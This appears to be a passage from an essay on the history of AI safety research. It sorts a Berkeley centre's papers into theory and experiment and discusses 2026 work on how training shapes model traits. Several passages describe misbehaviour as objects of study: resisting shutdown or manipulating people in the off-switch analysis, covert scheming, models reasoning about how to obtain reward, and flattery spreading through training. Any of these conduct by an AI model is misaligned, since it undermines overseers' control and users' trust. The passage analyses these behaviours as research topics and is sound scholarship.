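| 7a | Literal or pedagogic humans | 2019 | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 9a | Negotiable reinforcement learning | 2018 | yes | yes | – | – |
| 11a | Löb's theorem with limited proofs | 2016 | yes | – | – | – |
| 12a | Adversarial policies | 2019 | – | – | – | yes |
| 13a | Preferences in the state of the world | 2019 | – | yes | – | – |
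| | **Total** | | **8** | **13** | **4** | **4** |

Of the sixteen papers, eight prove a theorem, fifteen report some kind of experiment, and seven do both. Only Critch's paper on Löb's theorem has no experiment.

In four of the seven papers that combine theory and experiment, the only experiment is a small simulation. Two others combine a theorem with data from people, and the assistive bandit paper combines theorems with a trained neural network. No paper combines a theorem, human participants and a neural network.

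A "yes" can also stand for different amounts of work. Malik and colleagues' study of twelve people takes up one paragraph of their main text, but it counts the same as the *Overcooked* study, in which sixty people played. Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations that sixty people had given in an earlier experiment, and recruited no one themselves. If only new data counted, the number of papers with human participants would fall from four to three.

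The papers themselves need checking, because the centre's own descriptions of them can be inaccurate. Russell describes four of the papers under item 6 as first attempts at assistance games with "actual humans", but one of them, the paper on learning people's biases, used only programs as demonstrators.

### The same papers under other rules

The researchers use the word "empirical" broadly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call their grid simulation "empirical confirmation" that teaching works better than expert behaviour. Malik and colleagues use "empirical comparison" for tests of how quickly and how well their algorithms plan. In one test, with four possible recipes and the same number of samples, their approximate planner earned 0.63 on average and the standard one 0.43. This is useful evidence about an algorithm, but the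 test could not have shown that people behave differently from the model.

If small simulations do not count as experiments, only three papers have both a theorem and an experiment, down from seven. Another four then have neither: the two on inverse reward design, the one on pragmatic robots and the one on the state of the world. Each of these four introduces a mathematical model of what a person's choices reveal and tests it only in small simulations.

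These four papers also account for most of the difficulty in giving each paper a single label for its main result. The main contribution of *Inverse Reward Design*, for example, could be the formula that treats a written reward as evidence, or the finding that robots using the formula mostly stayed out of the lava. If a new model counts as theory even without a theorem, eleven of the sixteen papers are theory and five are experiment. If theory requires a theorem, these four papers count as experiment instead, which makes seven theory and nine experiment.

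| Rule | Theory only | Both | Experiment only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method used | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Any method used, ignoring small simulations | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Main result, new models count as theory | 11 | – | 5 | – |
| Main result, only theorems count as theory | 7 | – | 9 | – |

Milli and Dragan's paper was also hard to classify. It counts as experiment in the last two rows because its most informative result was how people's behaviour departed from the theorem's predictions. Someone who thought the theorem mattered more would count it as theory, making the last row an even split of eight and eight.

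Counting every method a paper uses is easier for someone else to repeat, since it requires fewer judgements about importance. But it gives a one-page simulation as much weight as the theorem it illustrates. Labelling each paper by its main result avoids this problem, though the choice of label is disputable for five of the sixteen papers.

### Whether the mix changed over time

Whether theorems became less common depends on how we date the papers. We can use the year a paper first became public, often as a preprint, or the year a conference or journal published it.

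| Year | Papers, by first appearance | With a theorem | Papers, by publication | With a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2018 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2019 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2020 | – | – | 1 | 0 |

When papers are dated by first appearance, the share containing a theorem fell from all three in 2016 to two of six in 2019. When they are dated by publication, the share was exactly half in each year from 2017 to 2019. Only three papers change year between the two methods: the off-switch paper moves from 2016 to 2017, the paper on Löb's theorem from 2016 to 2019, and the one on adversarial policies from 2019 to 2020. The decline depends on how these three papers are dated, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

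Using the dates in the progress report's list of outputs would add more errors. The list dates the paper on pragmatic robots to 2019 and Milli and Dragan's to 2020, but the report's appendix correctly gives 2017 and 2019.

Other kinds of experiment became more common whichever way the papers are dated. None of the sixteen papers used human participants before 2018, and none tested a neural network before 2019. However, this partly reflects which papers the centre chose to list, because its members were doing both kinds of research earlier. The appendix includes a 2017 paper on deep learning from demonstrations for robots, and another from that year on how well people and robots work together when the robot infers the person's goal. Tucker, Gleave and Russell were training networks on video games in 2018.

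### What the list leaves out

Russell notes that the list excludes work from the groups at Cornell and Michigan. It also omits a good deal of Berkeley's work. Earlier sections describe nine papers from 2017 to 2019 that appear in the appendix but not among the selected outputs. These include Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's work on dividing up reward design, the networks trained to predict people's choices between gambles, and the essay comparing reward functions to contracts.

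Adding all nine would give a sample of 25 papers. The number that test neural networks would double from four to eight, and the number with human participants would rise from four to six. The number of participants would grow even more. The four such papers already in the sample tested their robots or models on 144 people, including the sixty whose data Milli and Dragan reused, while Ratner and colleagues alone had 330 participants across their five studies. The essay on contracts would also be the first paper in the sample whose main result is an argument in prose, because the current selection covers only technical papers and so leaves out Russell's book.

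Dragan co-wrote twelve of the sixteen papers, including all four with human participants. The papers are therefore not independent of one another, and the sample reflects one research group's habits more than its size suggests. The four she did not co-write are on active inverse reward design, negotiable reinforcement learning, Löb's theorem and adversarial policies.

The appendix is much broader, with about 180 entries. Halpern, at Cornell, is an author of at least 25, mainly about causality, game theory and how groups of computers can reach agreement. Wellman and Baveja, at Michigan, account for at least 15 more, on subjects such as auctions, financial markets and reinforcement learning. Griffiths is an author of more than 30, most of them in psychology. One argues that anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first guess, is a sensible use of limited mental effort. Other entries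 cover robots handing objects to people and self-driving cars that behave courteously.

Sorting all 180 papers would probably add more purely theoretical papers, because of Halpern's work, and more with human participants, because of Griffiths's. It might also reduce the share that combine theory with experiment, since many of the additions come from specialists in one or the other. But much of this work has little to do with controlling advanced AI, so the larger sample would show what the centre's members did as academics in general rather than what they did about AI safety.

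The appendix also needs cleaning before anyone could count its entries. One entry lists a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, as the author of a paper on visual navigation. Another is a patent application for generating and altering pictures of faces. A paper by Wellman and two colleagues on bidding in auctions is dated 2012, four years before the centre opened. But its entry places it in volume 102 of *Games and Economic Behavior*, and another entry dates volume 104 of that journal to 2017. So 2012 is probably the year of an earlier version, and the journal published the paper after the centre opened.

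### Whose papers they are

The centre has a stronger claim to some of the sixteen papers than to others. The CIRL preprint predates the centre's launch, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name the centre as one of five supporters of the work, along with two US defence research programmes, the Future of Life Institute and a Berkeley centre for research on deep learning and driving. All four authors joined or helped lead the new centre, so the paper is part of its intellectual history, but the centre did not prompt them to write it.

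The paper on Löb's theorem has a weaker connection to the centre. Russell explains that researchers at MIRI had conjectured the result before Critch found a way to formalise it, and he credits the centre only with taking the paper through peer review.

Removing only this paper would leave fifteen, all of which include an experiment, so the centre's most purely theoretical paper is also the one it has the least claim to. Removing CIRL as well would leave fourteen, six of which prove a theorem.

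An independent reviewer who published yearly surveys of AI safety research for donors credited the work differently again. In the 2016 survey, the reviewer found no track record to judge at the centre, because the papers on its website all seemed to predate it. The reviewer treated CIRL as Russell's earlier work and the paper on Löb's theorem as MIRI's. In the 2017 survey, the reviewer also placed Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning under MIRI, although Russell co-wrote one version. Without these three lines of work, five of the remaining thirteen papers contain theorems.

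### How outsiders sorted the work

In the surveys from 2017 to 2019, the same reviewer discussed eight of the sixteen papers individually as the centre's work, which provides a partial check on the centre's own selection. Three of the eight prove a theorem, compared with eight of the full sixteen. Two have human participants and three test neural networks, so both kinds of experiment have at least as large a share as on the centre's list.

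This fits the reviewer's 2018 description of the centre as much more applied, and more focused on machine learning, than MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the surveys are a selective sample, meant to help donors compare each organisation's output with its budget. The 2017 survey was brief about the centre because the centre was not looking for money at the time. It omitted *Inverse Reward Design*, for example. The 2019 survey covered only the centre's work that the reviewer considered most relevant.

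A bibliographic database released in 2020 was more systematic. Its two compilers tried to find every formally written paper that safety organisations had produced since 2016 on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They found about 360. They also included about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and papers from elsewhere, but did not try to cover these completely.

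The database's compilers divided the papers into "technical" and "meta" safety. Technical safety is about how AI systems work and how to design them, while meta safety covers forecasting, governance and plans for deployment. A theorem about programs that read each other's code and an experiment with simulated wrestlers would both be technical. The compilers also recorded each item's publication type, such as journal article or conference paper, but not its methods, so the database can show how much technical work the centre produced but not how much of it was theory.

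The rule for attribution is clearer. The compilers generally assigned a paper to an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged its funding, and they split the credit equally when several organisations qualified. By this rule, the centre would get some credit for CIRL because the paper acknowledges the centre's support. MIRI would get credit for the Löb paper because of the affiliation listed on it.

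The compilers had the same problem with dates. They dated a preprint by its first appearance and changed the date when a journal or conference published it, so a year's total could shrink later. They counted 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, and could not explain the drop. They suggested missing papers, the pandemic and a move towards blog posts as possible causes, and warned against drawing strong conclusions.

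Under their most disputed rule, they included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and excluded it if someone would probably have written it anyway. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley machine learning researcher who had spoken at the centre's seminar, objected that people tend to judge motivation by an organisation's name. He thought most of the included papers from the centre and from DeepMind would fail the test, though he considered them great papers.

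His main example was verification, proving that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. He argued that if a few researchers at MIRI had worked on this without attracting much interest, the database would probably have included their papers. But of the two early papers that led many other academics to take up the subject, the database included only the one Steinhardt co-wrote. He also thought it left out relevant work by two PhD students, though he admitted he was biased in their favour.

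One of the compilers replied that "motivated" referred to the choice of topic, not to anyone's personal concern for safety. A topic qualified if it was unusually likely to lead to results that would make transformative AI safer. He agreed that the rule could favour known safety organisations, and proposed applying it more strictly to everyone, which would exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers and most of DeepMind's work on similar topics. He said that judging papers by their influence might be better, but that he lacked the expertise to do that for hundreds of papers in a side project.

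Steinhardt accepted that a stricter rule would be fairer if it applied equally to the centre and DeepMind, but he had no quick alternative. The question of motivation can be set aside for the sixteen papers only because the centre chose them. A robotics group with no interest in advanced AI could have written the study of people who misjudge a spacecraft's controls, and then neither the centre's list nor, probably, the database would have included it.

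## Whether the centre's record undercuts the split between theory and experiment

Sixteen papers from one centre can disprove some versions of the split between theory and experiment but have no bearing on others. Some writers claim that a theoretical period gave way to an experimental one, and others that two communities worked separately. Much of the argument, though, is about which method is more likely to make AI safe, not about history.

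### Periods, communities and methods

Burden (2023) divides the history of work on existential risk from AI into periods in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom moved the subject from speculation to arguments based on decision theory, treating a future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. The modern period begins shortly after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, when deep learning gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Burden contrasts the growing amount of experimental work since then with "the largely theoretical work pre-2014". Burden also summarises four modern research agendas, none of them the centre's, and describes MIRI's as an exception to the turn towards experiments.

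In a 2022 discussion on an AI safety forum, one writer described the split between theory and experiment as a chasm between the machine learning and AI safety communities. The writer said machine learning relied entirely on experimental results, while theory so dominated AI safety that people in the field denied experiments could mean much until it was too late. Another participant expected most of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be experimental. A third replied that the experiments of the previous five years had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment.

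Other critics of theory that year pointed to its track record. One, who had co-written an introduction to safety for machine learning researchers, argued that theory, meaning mathematical proofs, had done little to improve deep learning and so would probably do little to make it safe. This critic accepted that a usable theory would give firmer guarantees than trial and error. A commenter answered that theory had shaped machine learning for decades before deep learning became dominant, and that some failures of real systems had first appeared in theoretical arguments.

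An essay from the same period used the history of science to argue that theory needs experiments. The number of possible next steps in a long chain of reasoning grows exponentially, and without experiments nothing corrects a wrong one. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, but a theory of what limits such engines began to emerge only in the early nineteenth century. The essay treats Einstein's general relativity as a rare exception. Its author also wanted theory, because it allows results from today's systems to carry over to stronger ones, and called for "constant reciprocal interaction between theory and practice".

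Both sides can cite the centre's results. Textbook game theory predicted that agents trained with copies of themselves would cooperate badly with people, and the *Overcooked* experiment largely confirmed this. The same reasoning suggested that such agents would be safe in competition, but runners trained this way lost to a blocker that lay on the ground.

Someone could accept every criticism of theory in these debates and still believe that the same researchers did both kinds of work. The historical question is separate, and it contains at least four claims:

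| Claim about the early field | What would count against it | What the centre's papers show |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and organisations fell into two camps | People or organisations that did substantial work of both kinds | Several people did |
| Papers were either theory or experiment | Papers that prove a result and also run an experiment | Seven of sixteen, or three if small simulations don't count |
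| The field neglected experiments | Experiments in a large share of the whole field's work | Too small a sample to tell |
| The field neglected large neural networks | Experiments on the largest networks of the time | None |

### Two camps of people

Dragan co-wrote six of the eight papers with theorems, all four with human participants and three of the four that test neural networks. The more junior authors are better evidence that the same people did both theory and experiment, because a professor's name can appear on both kinds of paper if the laboratory employs both kinds of researcher. Hadfield-Menell, as a PhD student, proved theorems about CIRL and worked on the studies in which 330 people adjusted reward functions with sliders. Milli proved theorems about when a robot should disobey, then examined how sixty people had actually taught.

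Some researchers did both theory and experiment, and not only at the centre. Mindermann helped prove at Oxford that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, then worked with the centre's members on simulations of a robot that asks its designer questions. Michael Dennis helped train the opponents that made simulated robots fall over, and in 2022 he wrote with Critch and Russell about programs that cooperate by finding proofs.

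These careers show that not every researcher belonged to one camp. They are also a partial answer to the objection that the centre itself was divided, with Critch's theorem about proofs at one end and Reddy's spacecraft experiment at the other. There was a division of labour, and it would look sharper in the full list of 180 publications, which includes specialists such as Halpern and Griffiths. But the theoretical and experimental papers among the sixteen share too many authors to be the work of separate camps.

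The centre's mix of theory and experiment is compatible with a weaker claim, that most organisations leaned heavily towards one or the other. The independent reviewer who surveyed the field for donors called the centre "ML-orientated" in 2019, and described MIRI's work as very "pure" mathematics compared with that of other groups. By the reviewer's figures, MIRI spent $6 million that year, three times the centre's $2 million.

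Published papers are also a poor guide to MIRI's work by 2019, because it had announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. A count of the field's 2019 papers by method therefore understates MIRI's work, and outsiders can't tell which method the missing work used.

### Two kinds of paper

Seven papers combine a theorem with an experiment, or three by the stricter count. Either count disproves the claim that papers never mixed the two, though three would be compatible with saying they rarely did.

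A more demanding test is whether the experiment could have contradicted the theory. Malik and colleagues proved that their faster planning method still finds the best plan, and their study of twelve participants could not have contradicted that proof. It tested whether the resulting robot was useful to people. In the bandit paper, a trained network assisted simulated humans who behaved exactly as the researchers specified. Only Milli and Dragan compared a theorem's predictions with real people's behaviour, and the predictions partly failed.

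The *Overcooked* study also passes this test, but its theory was a textbook argument, so it is not one of the sixteen papers with theorems. Only two of those sixteen pass, and in eight the only experiment is a small simulation. The usual complaint that the centre's experiments mostly illustrate its models is therefore largely right.

Even so, researchers can learn something from an illustration. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, a robot with features missing from its model served its owner worse than one that simply obeyed, a result they had not built in. Shah and colleagues found that their robot would break a vase if it knew too precisely where Alice had started. Such results show what follows from a model when nobody can work it out by hand, though they cannot show that the model describes people accurately.

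Researchers outside the centre also combined proofs and tests in one paper. In 2019 Carey, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended earlier work on quantilisation. This method limits the damage from a flawed objective by having a machine choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. Carey proved some further results and tested the method, which often improved performance on the true objective but sometimes did worse than imitating people. The donors' reviewer thought the paper excellent and did not remark on the combination, which suggests that it was not especially unusual by then.

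### The field as a whole

The centre's record can't settle a claim about the whole field. It has no bearing on the years before 2014, because the centre opened in 2016. For the later years, it fits Burden's account that researchers turned towards experiments, since fifteen of the sixteen papers include one. The centre's theorems fit less well, because the chapter presents MIRI's agenda as the exception to this turn, yet the centre kept doing formal work alongside its experiments.

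Finding out whether the field as a whole neglected experiments between 2016 and 2019 would require sorting everyone's papers into theory and experiment. The bibliographic database released in 2020 lists 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019. Six of the centre's sixteen papers came out that year. Even if the database included all six, they would make up only 8% of the total, and it does not record the methods of the rest.

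In the 2022 forum discussion, someone asked whether any cautious people had tried experiments on alignment before Redwood Research, a laboratory founded in 2021. The answer, given from memory, named Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Only Shah had been at the centre, so this is some evidence that experiments were also under way elsewhere.

Another participant then said that Shah regarded his own experiments as work that might persuade other people to take the problem seriously, not as progress on alignment. That is second-hand, and Shah may have put it differently. Still, it shows what some people mean when they say that the field lacked experiments. They are asking whether the experiments helped, so a count of fifteen papers with experiments would not lead them to withdraw the complaint.

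### Small kitchens and large networks

The centre's record does not weaken the claim about large neural networks. The networks tested in its listed papers controlled simulated wrestlers, played a cooking game, assisted gamblers and planned routes on a grid, and none was a language model. The centre's members first attacked a network with superhuman ability, KataGo, in 2022.

"Neglected" is a harsh word for some of those years, though. Burden treats language models as the first systems to come close to being general-purpose, and cites GPT-3, from 2020, as the model that could do many tasks when given suitable instructions. Nobody could have experimented on such a system in 2016. By 2019 there were language models worth studying, but none of the centre's listed papers was about them.

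Historians of the field count a good deal of work in simple toy environments as experimental. Burden's chapter gives AI Safety Gridworlds as an example of experimental progress, though it also says that such benchmarks need much more development. In these toy environments, learning algorithms that were then among the best performed very badly on problems such as side effects and flawed rewards. Critics sometimes dismiss the centre's experiments altogether on the grounds that a grid with a vase on it is too far from a modern chatbot, but that standard would also exclude much of what these historians call experimental.

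The gridworld tests differ from most of the centre's simulations because they took existing algorithms, which other people had built for other purposes, and showed that those algorithms failed. In most of the centre's grid worlds, the researchers wrote the robot, the world and the person. Even a small world can produce a surprise if something in it comes from outside, such as a real participant or a network whose behaviour nobody specified. *Overcooked* meets that condition despite its small kitchen, because sixty strangers played in it.

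### One definition carried through

The better argument that the centre overcame the split is that it took one idea from a theorem to tests with people. A 2016 theorem showed that the best human player of a CIRL game may teach the robot, which raised the question of whether people do teach. Fisac and colleagues simulated people who did, Malik and colleagues made the planning fast enough to try a robot with twelve participants, and by 2019 Milli and Dragan had checked the teaching model against data from sixty people.

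Over three years, a theorem about ideal players led to a measurement of real ones, and the results qualified the theorem's practical advice. This comes close to the interaction between theory and practice recommended in the 2022 essay. A group that did only theory would probably not have collected the data, and without the theory, experimenters would have had no reason to ask whether people who teach a robot behave differently from people who ignore it.

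However, the later papers draw less on CIRL than they appear to. They rely heavily on a formula for a noisily rational person, but that formula is older than CIRL. The *Overcooked* agents trained with a fixed imitation of a person and did not solve a CIRL game, and the adversarial wrestlers are unrelated to CIRL. Of the four papers that test neural networks, only the one on the assistive bandit uses a CIRL-style game. In 2019 the donors' reviewer filed the *Overcooked* paper under "CIRL", along with the papers on the bandit, the biased demonstrators and the unbroken vase, but these informal labels show only that an outsider saw a resemblance.

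When researchers finally scaled the game up in the 2025 Minecraft study, they kept its definition but replaced the exact planning methods with trained networks and approximate search. Sceptics of theory can fairly point out that the proofs about how to compute the solution mattered less in the end than the description of the problem.

### What "theory" refers to

People who argue about theory in AI safety do not all mean the same thing by the word. In the 2022 discussion, one participant said that theory had established the whole problem, and gave Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. The other preferred to call such work "problem advocacy", and reserved most of her doubts for mathematics that tries to solve the problem, such as embedded agency and logical inductors, which assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. They disagreed more about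 whether to call the book theory than about its value.

The centre's formal papers belong in yet another category. In the flat with the white rug, the robot moves between four rooms, but none of them contains the computer that runs it. CIRL makes the same simplification. MIRI's researchers drop it in their work on embedded agency, where they study how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, including the machinery it thinks with. Burden explains that the motive is to prepare for the case where alignment is very hard and deep learning systems are already much more complex than anyone understands, because researchers may then need a rigorous account of intelligence before they can align anything. The drawback is that deep learning might reach superintelligence before the mathematics is ready.

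Both kinds of theory cover the off switch. In MIRI's 2015 analysis, a machine resists shutdown if shutting down is worth too little to it, and manipulates people into pressing the button if it is worth too much. If the designers balance the two exactly, the machine has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The centre's off-switch game is also a proof about an idealised machine, but its model includes a noisily rational person, whose behaviour researchers can compare with that of real people.

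This made experiments possible, because an experimenter can check whether people choose as the model predicts. If they don't, the theorem is still valid, but advice based on it may be wrong. Löb's theorem involves no prediction about people. Critch and colleagues put their puzzle about cooperating programs to about 100 computer scientists, but the programs cooperate whatever people guess, so the wrong guesses were evidence only about computer scientists' intuitions.

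The centre is also a weaker counterexample if the split is between MIRI's kind of mathematics and experiments with machine learning systems, which is what many critics of theory had in mind. The centre's models of people and machines were not mathematics of that kind. Of the sixteen papers, only Critch's on Löb's theorem clearly was, and it began at MIRI and has no experiment. The centre combined experiments with a type of theory that was unusually easy to test, and did little about the hardest part of the split, which was connecting MIRI's kind of mathematics with experiments.

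One could reply that this definition preserves the split by narrowing what counts as theory. CIRL, the off-switch game and the proofs about obedience are all mathematics about idealised robots, so a claim that "theory" and "experiment" divided the field seems to cover them. Anyone who means to exclude them should say so. Eight of the centre's papers contain theory in the ordinary sense, and most of the people who wrote them also ran experiments.

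### A mixed case from 2026

The argument has changed since then, partly because researchers now have powerful models to test. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and used to focus on evaluating existing models. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evaluations had become the organisation's second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo wanted to study how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behaviour. This is again a case for theory, made by people who have plenty of experimental data but want an explanation that also covers models they have not measured.

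The idea they are developing began as a prose argument. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that it causes rewarded behaviour. Patterns the model was already inclined towards start with an advantage.

A forum post from early 2026, *Physics of RL*, turned this into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about how to obtain reward and those that just do the task. Let p be the share that reason about reward, s₁ their success rate and s₀ the success rate of the others. The core of the model resembles a standard equation for competing populations:

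rate of change of p ∝ p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

If reasoning about reward succeeds more often than the direct approach, its share of attempts, p, grows. But both skills improve with practice, and when p is 1%, the direct approach gets 99% of the practice and may catch up first. With enough kinds of task, reasoning about reward wins if it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs. On a graph of these two quantities with logarithmic scales, the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line.

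The author called several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the clean division into two types of attempt, and saw little point in refining the mathematics until someone had tested it. Analysing existing large training runs seemed hopeless because too many things vary at once, so the author proposed building small language models in which researchers could set or measure each quantity. Commenters found other gaps, such as the lack of any cost for learning a skill.

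*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait can spread because it tends to accompany something else that selection favours. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the weight that training gives the answer. Suppose a chatbot gets half its answers right, and 60% of the right answers flatter the user but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Half of all its answers are therefore flattering. If training rewards only correctness and doubles the weight of right answers, two thirds of the answers will be right, and the flattering share rises to ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 40%, or 53%. Nobody rewarded flattery. If no answer had flattered to begin with, the covariance would be zero and there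 would be nothing to spread.

The researchers first trained a policy that was just a table of probabilities, and built in a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action but played no part in the reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, as the Price equation predicts. This experiment is an illustration, much like the centre's simulated humans. The researchers then trained small language models and tracked traits in both the text and the network's internal activity. The full Price equation is an accounting identity, so no experiment could refute it, but an experiment can test how much of a real model's change the covariance explains.

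Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) appeared on 3 December. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on language models and different training pipelines. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits before they can design remedies for the root cause. Teun van der Weij, the first-named author, had commented on drafts of *Physics of RL*.

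This paper mixes theory and experiment by any of the rules used to sort the centre's papers. It also meets the objection about small worlds, because its mathematics describes the training of language models and its experiments train them. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. According to a note on the paper, its wider research agenda is that of the Apollo authors alone, so the author list is not evidence that the four organisations now agree about theory.

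The paper also criticises the current discussion of how traits spread as still dominated by "qualitative arguments", and offers measurement as a way to test them. On this question, at least, the divide in 2026 was between arguments in prose on one side and mathematics and experiments on the other.
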